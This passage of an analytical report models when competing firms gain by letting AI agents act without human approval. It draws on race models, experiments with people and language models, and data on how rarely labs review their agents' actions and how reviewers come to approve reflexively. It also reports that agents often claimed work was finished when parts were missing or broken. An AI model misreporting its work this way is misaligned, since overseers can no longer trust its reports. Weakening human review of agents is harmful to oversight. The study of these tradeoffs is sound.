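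Such proof would also raise the threshold. Suppose the actor becomes convinced that its rival would leave it 30% of the prize's value, which reduces the winner's advantage *W* from 1 to 0.7. With *C* = 1 and a 15% risk, the multiplier the actor needs to switch first rises from 2.5 to 7. If the rival has already switched, it rises only from 1.71 to 2.01.

The two sides may not need to know each other's attitudes to risk if they can penalize broken promises. Suppose autonomy doubles an actor's odds, and a cautious actor (*C* = 1) faces a tolerant rival (*C* = 0). The rival would gain 6.7% of the prize by switching while the cautious actor stayed restrained, so it would be deterred if switching meant forfeiting a deposit worth 7% of the prize.

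The rival should be willing to pay the deposit. Without a deposit, both actors switch and the rival's expected payoff is 42.5% of the prize, compared with 50% if both stay restrained. We therefore could not infer anything about its attitude to disaster from its willingness to sign. The deposit would still work, but somebody would have to verify that the rival's reviewers were really checking what the agents did.

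## Repeated choices, timing and behaviour in experiments

So far, each actor has chosen its approval rule once. A real firm can review the rule every month, watch its rival, or wait. The threshold for a single choice may then be too low, because switching can provoke the rival into switching too, or too high, because a rival that switches first can take the prize before a restrained firm reacts.

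### When the rival can respond

In the running example with *m* = 3 and a premium of 10%, the two equal firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If they choose only once, both switch.

Suppose the contest goes on for years. Each firm stays restrained while the other does, and switches for good once it discovers that the other has switched. Compared with mutual restraint, the first firm to switch gains $12,600 a month until its rival responds, and loses $30,000 a month afterwards.

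Let *F* be the fraction of the contest's total value that still lies ahead when the rival responds. The first firm to switch wins extra business, *G*, only until then, but bears the error bill, *L*, throughout. Switching pays if (1 - *F*)*G* is greater than *L*, or:

G > L / (1 - F)

This is the one-shot condition with a larger error bill, so the earlier formula gives the new thresholds.

| Value still ahead when the rival responds (*F*) | Threshold at *m* = 1 | Threshold at *m* = 3 |
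|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 7% |
| 25% | 31% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 133% | 33% |
| 90% | None suffices | None suffices |

If the contest has a 5% chance of ending each month and the rival takes six months to respond, *F* is about 74% and the threshold at *m* = 3 is about 30%. If the rival responds within a month, no premium makes switching worthwhile.

Repetition makes restraint possible here but doesn't guarantee it. At any premium above 7%, mutual switching is still an equilibrium, and two firms will both switch if each expects the other to. The threat also depends on each firm seeing the other's approval rule. A firm that wrongly concluded its rival had switched would end the restraint.

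### A race with a finishing line

The threat of a response does little to deter switching if the first firm to switch can win the whole contest before its rival reacts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind, in which two players compete for a prize *B* that goes to whoever first completes a fixed amount of development. A safe player needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe player works *s* times as fast, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds, but it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Unsafe play corresponds roughly to switching, and *s* to the output multiplier *A*.

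Players also earn a little in each round, but in a short race the prize matters far more. The model counts average earnings per round, which depend on the two players' choices:

- Two safe players earn *B*/(2*W*) each.
- Two unsafe players earn (1 - *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) each.
- An unsafe player facing a safe one earns (1 - *p*)*sB*/*W*, and the safe player gets none of the prize.

Two safe players do better as a group than two unsafe ones when *p* > 1 - 1/*s*, but this condition doesn't determine what players will do. Han and colleagues assume that players tend to copy others who earn more. Under that assumption, safe play is more likely to displace unsafe play than the reverse when *p* > 1 - 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because unsafe players earn a full prize against safe rivals and half a prize against unsafe ones, while safe players earn half a prize against each other and nothing against unsafe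 rivals.

At a given risk *p*, unsafe play takes over once the speed edge *s* exceeds 1/(3(1 - *p*)), but it benefits the group only once *s* exceeds 1/(1 - *p*). At a 75% risk, a speed edge between 1.33 and 4 therefore leads to unsafe play that leaves everyone worse off.

The payoffs also imply that, in a one-shot game, unsafe play is better against a safe rival if *s* exceeds a threshold of 1/(2(1 - *p*)). It is always better against an unsafe rival, since a safe player can't win.

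| Risk of disaster | Speed at which imitation favours unsafe play | Speed at which it pays against a safe rival | Speed at which it benefits the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any edge | Any edge | 2 |
| 60% | Any edge | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 5 | 10 |

In this model, at a 75% risk, a player sure of its rival's restraint needs a premium of 100% to switch, but imitation favours switching at a premium of only 33%. A player choosing its best response would also switch at 33% if it thought there was an even chance that the rival was unsafe.

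The speed needed to favour unsafe play falls further with more competitors. At a 90% risk, imitation favours unsafe play above a speed of 3.33 with two players, 1.82 with three, and 1 with five. In a larger group, a safe player is more likely to meet at least one unsafe rival, and one is enough to take the prize.

These speeds depend on how the model accounts for time. The faster player always wins, whether its edge is 1% or 100%, so a bigger edge only brings the prize sooner, which raises earnings per round. Counting earnings per round makes sense for a firm that can start another race as soon as it finishes this one. If the players cared only about the total prize, *s* would drop out of the calculation. Imitation would then favour unsafe play at any risk below 67%, and the group would never benefit from unsafe play.

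#### When the race is long

In a very long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize because the prize is so distant. Players can then gain by starting safe and afterwards copying the rival's previous move, a strategy known as direct reciprocity. This strategy fails in a short race because a player that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

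With the paper's main values and no chance of detection by a regulator, imitation favours unconditional safety over unsafe play only if the risk of disaster is above 64%. The paper's formula puts the threshold for the copying strategy at 25%, but it leaves out the copying player's own risk of disaster. Against an unsafe rival, that player also plays unsafe from the second round onwards, and including its risk raises the threshold to 50%. Reciprocity still helps restraint survive, but less than the published threshold suggests.

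### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race into an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Most of those excluded ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

As in the race game described earlier, unsafe steps were 1.5 times as long as safe ones but exposed the winner to a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, and unsafe steps earned more.

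A setback wiped out everything earned in the race and could also hit players who tied. The risk of a setback was proportional to the fraction of unsafe steps, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The table compares people's choices from the second round onwards with the predictions of an imitation model. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports these predictions for players who strongly favour the more successful strategy.

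| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The model predicts a sharp threshold between 60% and 90%, but people behaved almost identically at those two levels, which the researchers had planned from the start to compare. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate is hard to interpret because the groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences in behaviour between the groups were not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

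A worked calculation of a player's average points in a race of exactly nine rounds suggests one reason why the maximum risk mattered so little.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
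| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

A player needs only one unsafe step to beat a safe rival, and that step creates only a 10% risk even when the maximum risk is set at 90%. The maximum matters much more to a player who is unsafe throughout. Likewise, a firm may switch at risks that would rule out permanent autonomy if it can drop human approval briefly, take a decisive lead and then restore approval.

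#### Following the rival and falling behind

When a player had been safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe step were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just taken one. This fits the idea that people respond to a rival's switch, but some of the apparent response may reflect differences between pairs. In the researchers' planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to unsafe play than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high (*p* = 0.057).

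The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step they were behind. That result was significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the effect reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to make another unsafe choice. The researchers had not planned any of these tests of race position.

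The rules gave players who were behind a strong reason to take risks. Suppose a player has played safe for eight rounds and trails by half a step, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival plays safe in what turns out to be the final round. Another safe step leaves the player with 8.6 points, while an unsafe step earns a tie and an average of 54 points. A player too far behind to catch up could also take unsafe steps at no risk, because losers never suffered a setback. In reality, agents' errors can still ruin a firm that is losing, so the game probably exaggerates how attractive autonomy is to firms that are behind.

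Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) is one model of how international competition can similarly encourage states to use risky technology. The choice of a state that is behind should depend on whether the technology could close the gap and on how much an accident would still harm the state after it had lost the competition.

Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their unsafe play (correlation -0.015). This doesn't show that attitudes to risk are irrelevant when firms decide about autonomy. The stakes were only a few pounds, and the button labels "safe" and "unsafe" may have influenced people more than the odds did.

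### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe steps 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%. However, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, but one of the weakest predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

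Claude Opus 5 behaved most like an actor with a sharp threshold. It almost always took unsafe steps when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. People varied much more. The researchers sorted players' sequences of moves into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the human participants, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

The share of unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk instead of very cautious. A firm that asks an AI agent whether to switch might therefore get an answer that reflects the attitude to risk it wrote into the prompt.

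The researchers warn that a model may make plausible moves without understanding the game. When they asked another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the race, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. The seven models were not asked these questions and might have done better.

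Qwen's choices also depended on arbitrary labels. The researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through several stories. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. An actor that compared gains and losses would have ignored the letters, so researchers can't use results like these to estimate a threshold.

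The language models' unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Han and colleagues' model suggests it would. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. The payments in each round also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of competition.

### Choosing when to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will develop a dangerous technology before stopping for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped.

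A firm deciding whether to continue development weighs the growth in its future profits against the risk of losing them. If another month of development brings a 2% chance of losing all future profits, that month's work must raise those profits by at least 2% to be worthwhile. When two initially equal firms share a fixed prize, one needs a productivity lead of about 4% at *m* = 1, or 1.3% at *m* = 3, to gain that much. This is close to the one-shot threshold for an error bill of 1% of the prize, but here the firm repeats the comparison as the technology advances and the danger grows.

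#### The mistake of treating the rival as frozen

The firm may misjudge its lead. If it assumes that its rival's technology will stay the same, it will expect another month of work to give it an advantage. But if the rival also works for another month, the advantage never appears.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, development never goes beyond the point at which a firm making this mistake would stop. A firm can stop there without fear of being overtaken, because the rival sees it stop, now faces a competitor whose technology really is frozen, and has no reason to go on either. Development also never ends before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

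One of their examples uses the difference form of the contest success function. A firm's prize grows by 30% a year with its own technology, and the risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and rises by 40% a year (all continuously compounded). The table gives the range of stopping points for three values of *k* and the calculated chance of disaster before each point.

| Decisiveness (*k*) | Earliest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
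|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | 22% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 44% | 3.5 years | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 years | 36% | 4.7 years | 94% |

If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 years in every row, because neither gains on the other when both continue. But at *k* = 1, a firm that assumes its rival will stay where it is expects its own profits to grow by 80% a year, with 50 percentage points of that coming from taking the rival's share. It would continue until the risk of disaster also reached 80% a year.

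Firms can go that far without making this mistake. In the equilibrium that the researchers plot for *k* = 1, both firms understand the game perfectly and still stop only at the latest point, because stopping earlier would let the rival continue alone and take business from the firm that stopped.

#### When stopping is visible only later

If a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a delay, stopping first becomes less attractive, because the firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices and the danger continues in the meantime. Each firm would therefore like the other to stop first, and development can go beyond the latest point in the table. When detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

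Racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if detection is very slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, this requires an average detection delay of 15 years in a race that would end in disaster after one year on average. Slow detection alone is therefore unlikely to cause racing until disaster when the danger is this great.

The distrust described in the last section can matter more. With an average delay of two years in the same example, under their formulas, endless racing is the only equilibrium if each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above 17%, a firm does better to stop first than to race forever, even though its rival will notice late. These percentages are low because stopping together is worth ten years' profit, compared with only 1.2 for racing forever.

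The firms in this model can't reverse their decisions, but a real firm that restores human approval can drop it again the next month, so its rival has less reason to treat the decision as final.

### Letting a rival go first

A restrained firm can also learn from a rival that has switched. If both use the same AI model, the firm can infer from the rival's losses what its own agents might do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this incentive over two periods. Each firm can deploy its AI immediately, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether the AI is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

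These firms are deciding whether to release a technology, whereas a restrained actor already uses its AI under supervision. But both face a similar choice between acting now and waiting for evidence.

The next table applies their formulas to a case where the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm with the market to itself would lose four times as much from an unsafe system as it would earn from a safe one, the first firm to deploy keeps 60% of the market, and both periods count equally. Each percentage is the highest chance of the AI being unsafe at which immediate deployment pays.

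| Unsafe systems that tests catch | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys now | If the firms maximised their joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.1% | 23.1% | 28.1% |
| 100% | 21.6% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

With imperfect tests, each firm would like to learn from the other. If the AI has a 24% chance of being unsafe, one firm deploys and the other waits for the results. At 26%, neither deploys, although both would earn more on average if they deployed together.

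When tests are perfect, a firm has no reason to wait for its rival's results, and losing the market becomes its main fear. At 21%, both firms deploy immediately even though they would earn more by testing first. At 22%, each firm does best by copying the other, so both may deploy only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out".

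#### A trial that the rival can copy

The incentive to wait can be even stronger when the prize is fixed. Suppose the premium in the running example is 5% at *m* = 3, so switching wins $21,900 of business a month. Neither firm knows what autonomous errors would cost. There is a 70% chance they cost nothing and a 30% chance they cost $100,000 a month, so the average is still $30,000.

A one-month trial would cost the firm $8,100 on average but settle the question for both firms. If the rival copied a successful trial immediately, the firms would be equal again and the first firm would never recover its loss. To break even, the first firm would have to keep its lead for about half a month after the trial. Firms whose methods are easy to copy therefore have a reason not to switch first. A firm that can keep its results secret may switch below the one-shot threshold just to learn.

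### Which way the threshold moves

The one-shot threshold is probably too low for a market that will last for years if rivals can see a switch and respond to it. The chance to learn from others' mistakes raises the threshold further. In a short race for a single prize, rivals respond too late to deter a switch, so the threshold is lower for an actor that doubts its rival's restraint or imitates successful risk-takers. A lead that rivals can't close also lowers the threshold.

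In the stopping model, the threshold can move in either direction. A growing danger eventually makes restraint worthwhile, but decisive competition and slow detection delay that point.

In the experiments, people's choices did not show the sharp change at the threshold that the imitation model predicted. A firm that uses the threshold to predict rivals' behaviour should therefore expect some to switch below it and others to stay restrained well above it.

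## What current evidence says about the size of the threshold

To compare its threshold with its autonomy premium, a firm needs numbers for both. Rough estimates of the premium for software work range from 11% to 25%. Decisiveness is harder to estimate, and the value in Gan's model of AI laboratories comes from an assumption about how hard the laboratories race.

### Measuring the autonomy premium

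An ideal study would randomly assign similar jobs to agents that need approval and agents that don't, then count the useful work each group finished. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among customers who use Claude Code's autonomous mode. This is the right comparison, but those customers chose the mode themselves.

Another estimate comes from the time people spend on review. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of replacing human reviewers with AI agents, cites a figure of 10–15% for the share of working hours that developers at large organisations spend reviewing code. If they stopped reviewing and used those hours equally productively, their output would rise by 11% to 18%. This calculation covers all code, not only code written by AI, and leaves out the time that finished work spends waiting for a reviewer. The result is too high if somebody later has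 to fix problems a reviewer would have caught.

Agents' code may need more checking than people's. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding, and 41% often found that an agent had claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken. A firm that switches still has to find and fix those parts before the work is useful.

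For some jobs, supervising an agent takes more time than the agent saves. One respondent to the survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) described "a point where time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". A restrained firm should give such jobs to a person, which lowers the premium. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, a supervised agent 80 and an autonomous agent 40. Autonomy doubles output compared with the supervised agent, but raises it by only 50% compared with the person.

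Review can also change as people get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, and review delays increased about 3.5-fold. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval rates for human code in the same projects fell. The reviewers may have learned when to trust agents, but the researchers think it more likely that a growing workload led them to approve reflexively. Both changes make switching more attractive, because longer delays raise the autonomy premium and review prevents fewer errors when approval is careless.

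Leading laboratories already check very little of what their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of those, which is at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. These figures describe checks on agents' records, and people may still approve the most important actions. But for routine coding, such laboratories have probably already gained most of the productivity edge that autonomy offers.

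### Studies that compare AI with no AI

Many productivity studies only compare using AI with not using it. Calculating the autonomy premium from them would take two results, one for autonomous agents and one for supervised agents. If autonomous agents doubled output and supervised agents raised it by 60%, the premium would be 25% (2 / 1.6 = 1.25).

Even the simpler comparison, between working with and without AI, has become difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed their tasks and each task was randomly assigned to have AI allowed or not allowed (METR, 2026). In the first trial, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second trial began in August 2025 and had 57 developers. Developers returning from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits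 were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers the newer results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made task times hard to record. Developers who use their waiting time this way would also gain less from dropping approval.

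The speedup varied between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

People's own estimates are much higher. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average.

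The gap between speed and value also matters for autonomy. Agents working alone may finish many extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building a nice-to-have dashboard. These jobs raise the task count but do little to win customers, so a firm that counts tasks will overestimate its premium.

Reported gains inside AI companies are even larger. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

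METR later studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The study compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

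Supervised agents can bring considerable gains too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where people could step in when an agent needed help. The system made service faster without significantly changing its overall quality. A restrained firm keeps those gains, so they don't count towards its autonomy premium.

### Why the premium differs by task

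Autonomy raises useful output only if the time saved on supervision outweighs the work that fails without it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some idea of how much help agents need. Over the previous six months, more than half of agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

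The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users).

The last column gives an illustrative premium calculated from each success rate. The calculation assumes that every task would succeed with human help and that a firm discards the tasks that fail without it. It also assumes that the help takes as long as the agent's own work, so agents can attempt twice as many tasks alone.

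| Task | Success without help | Speed needed to match supervised output | Premium at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.3 times | 58% |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% | 2.2 times | -8% |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% | 2.9 times | -30% |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 4 times | -50% |

Where the premium is negative, the firm should stay restrained even if errors cause no losses. It could still stop requiring approval for monitoring alone. If monitoring made up a tenth of the firm's output, the 58% premium on monitoring would raise total output by about 6%, and the firm would have to weigh that gain only against the losses from monitoring errors.

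The number of agents per reviewer also matters. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. In METR's analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others ran 1.1 to 1.5. This doesn't prove that running more agents caused the savings, but an approval rule that stopped people from running more agents could greatly reduce productivity.

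Suppose an agent works for an hour on each job and then needs five minutes of a reviewer's time. One reviewer can keep up with 13 agents, and removing the review raises their output by about 8%. With 26 agents, the reviewer can approve only 12 jobs an hour while the agents could finish 26, so removing the review would raise output by 117%. A second reviewer would bring that figure back to 8%. A very high premium from removing review can therefore be a sign that a firm has too few reviewers, and hiring more may be a better response than switching.

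A restrained firm may also lose less than it first appears because it can use its resources elsewhere. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A restrained firm could similarly move agents that are waiting for approval to work that doesn't need it. However, OpenAI's restrictions were security measures rather than approval rules, and the figures measure computing power rather than output.

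### Estimating decisiveness from a market

If market shares follow the ratio form, one can estimate *m* by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of two firms' shares by the logarithm of the ratio of their quality:

m = ln(s1/s2) / ln(x1/x2)

Suppose one firm has 60% of a market, its only rival has 40%, and the first firm's service is 20% better. Then *m* is ln(1.5)/ln(1.2), or about 2.2. If the service is really only 10% better, *m* is about 4.3.

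Reputation can distort this estimate. If the larger firm would have 55% of the market even with equal quality, quality explains only the rise from 55% to 60%, and the estimate of *m* falls to 1.1. Changes over time are more informative because a stable reputation cancels out. If the firm's quality lead grows from 10% to 20% and its share rises from 55% to 60%, *m* is about 2.4.

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of quality for this purpose because the estimate of *m* depends on whether we count successes or mistakes. If one model solves 90% of a set of problems and another solves 80%, the first solves 12.5% more problems but makes half as many mistakes. With the same 60:40 market split, *m* is 3.4 if we count successes and 0.6 if we count mistakes. The right measure depends on what buyers care about.

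#### Problems with the data

Jia and colleagues explain that economists have rarely estimated contest functions because they usually can't observe effort. They use substitutes such as troop numbers or spending, which introduce measurement error. In a simple regression, random error in the measured quality gap makes *m* look too small. If half the variation in the measured gaps is noise, a true *m* of 3 will appear as 1.5. With an error bill of 5%, the calculated threshold would then be 14% instead of 7%.

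The outcome of a contest can also influence effort. In a study of professional basketball, Jia noted that teams may try less hard once they have secured their place in the league or lost hope of the playoffs, and that coaches bring on substitutes when a game is decided. To reduce this problem, Jia left out games with a lead of 20 points or more after three quarters and all regular-season games after 31 March. In AI, success may have the opposite effect, because a company with more customers can buy more computing power and build a better model. Its market share then partly causes its quality lead, so a simple comparison of the two overstates *m*.

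One remedy is to find an event that affects sales only by changing quality, which economists call an instrumental variable. An unexpected fault that made one company's agents less productive for a month might nearly meet this condition, if it didn't also damage the company's reputation. The data must also include some changes in who wins, because if the same firm beats every rival every time, the estimate of its advantage grows without limit.

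Even good data may not be enough to identify the right formula. According to a survey cited by Jia and colleagues, it would take an unrealistic amount of data to distinguish the logit form from the closely related probit form, in which luck follows a normal distribution.

#### Buyers with several suppliers

A lead in quality could matter more or less if customers use several AI suppliers. A buyer with accounts at two suppliers can move work to the better one in minutes, which makes the contest more decisive. But if it uses one for coding and the other for customer service, a general improvement in one may change nothing.

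Suppose a buyer has ten equally large kinds of work and gives six to one supplier and four to another. The first supplier improves by 10% and wins one more kind of work, so the split becomes 70:30. This change implies an *m* of about 4.6. If all the work had stayed where it was, *m* would have been zero. Both cases start from the same 60:40 split, so we can't tell how decisive quality is just from knowing that a buyer uses several suppliers.

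Fradkin and coauthors found that most of the demand for a new AI model comes from sources other than rival developers' users. This suggests that many buyers add a model or find a new use for one instead of leaving their supplier, which points to fairly low decisiveness in the short run. Decisiveness could be higher over a longer period, since buyers may need more time to change suppliers.

### What Gan's model assumes about decisiveness

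Gan asks how strong a contest would have to be to make AI laboratories race. In the main example, three laboratories are developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that puts a larger share of its computing power into research finishes sooner and is more likely to win the prize. The contest uses the difference form, a logit in arrival dates, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

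Gan measures the pressure to race by a "hurdle", which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. The danger is the cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing laboratory has a hurdle of 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their joint payoff. The racing hurdle has three parts:

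- 0.25% because each laboratory prefers to receive its payoff sooner
- 0.5% because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for all three
- 7.5% because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize

At the racing hurdle, the laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

#### How much of the extra risk the contest explains

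If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first took full account of the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

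The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it adds accepts three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second, for an average of 44%.

#### Why this is not evidence of real decisiveness

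Gan assumed that racing laboratories put 50% of their computing power into research and chose the contest's sensitivity to produce that share, rather than estimating the effect of a head start from market data. The 7.5% is the portion of the hurdle that the other two parts don't account for.

The sensitivity depends on the assumed size of the prize as well as the assumed research share, because a strong contest for a small prize creates the same pressure as a weak contest for a large one. Gan assumes the prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the race. If it made up a quarter, a one-year head start would have to multiply the odds by about 6 to produce the same behaviour. If it made up three quarters, the multiplier would be about 1.8.

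If autonomy made one laboratory's research 25% more productive in Gan's contest, that laboratory would finish in about 15.6 months instead of 18, and its odds against each rival would rise by a factor of about 1.2. In the ratio form, this corresponds to a decisiveness *m* of about 0.8. Laboratories can therefore race hard even when a lead has a modest effect on who wins, provided the prize is large and others bear most of the added danger.

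The calibration fails if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months, or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, because no contest sensitivity then produces the assumed 50% research share. With the other inputs unchanged, halving the sensitivity reduces the research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it raises them to 95% and 81%.

#### One laboratory's restraint

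The table adds two smaller cuts to Gan's example, in which one laboratory restrains itself and the other two respond. All three start with a research share of 50%.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three cut to that share | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
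| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A moderate cut is thus about as effective, relative to the same cut by everyone, as an almost complete stop.

### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, the hurdle rises with the number of laboratories, because each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals to win the prize from.

| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
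|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, total risk in Gan's examples still rises as their number grows, even though each may do less research.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter the race. Gan notes that their comparison divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each laboratory in Gan's model brings its own computing power.

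The two models differ more on how competitors respond when a single firm holds back. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach. In Gan's, they may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they dropped out.

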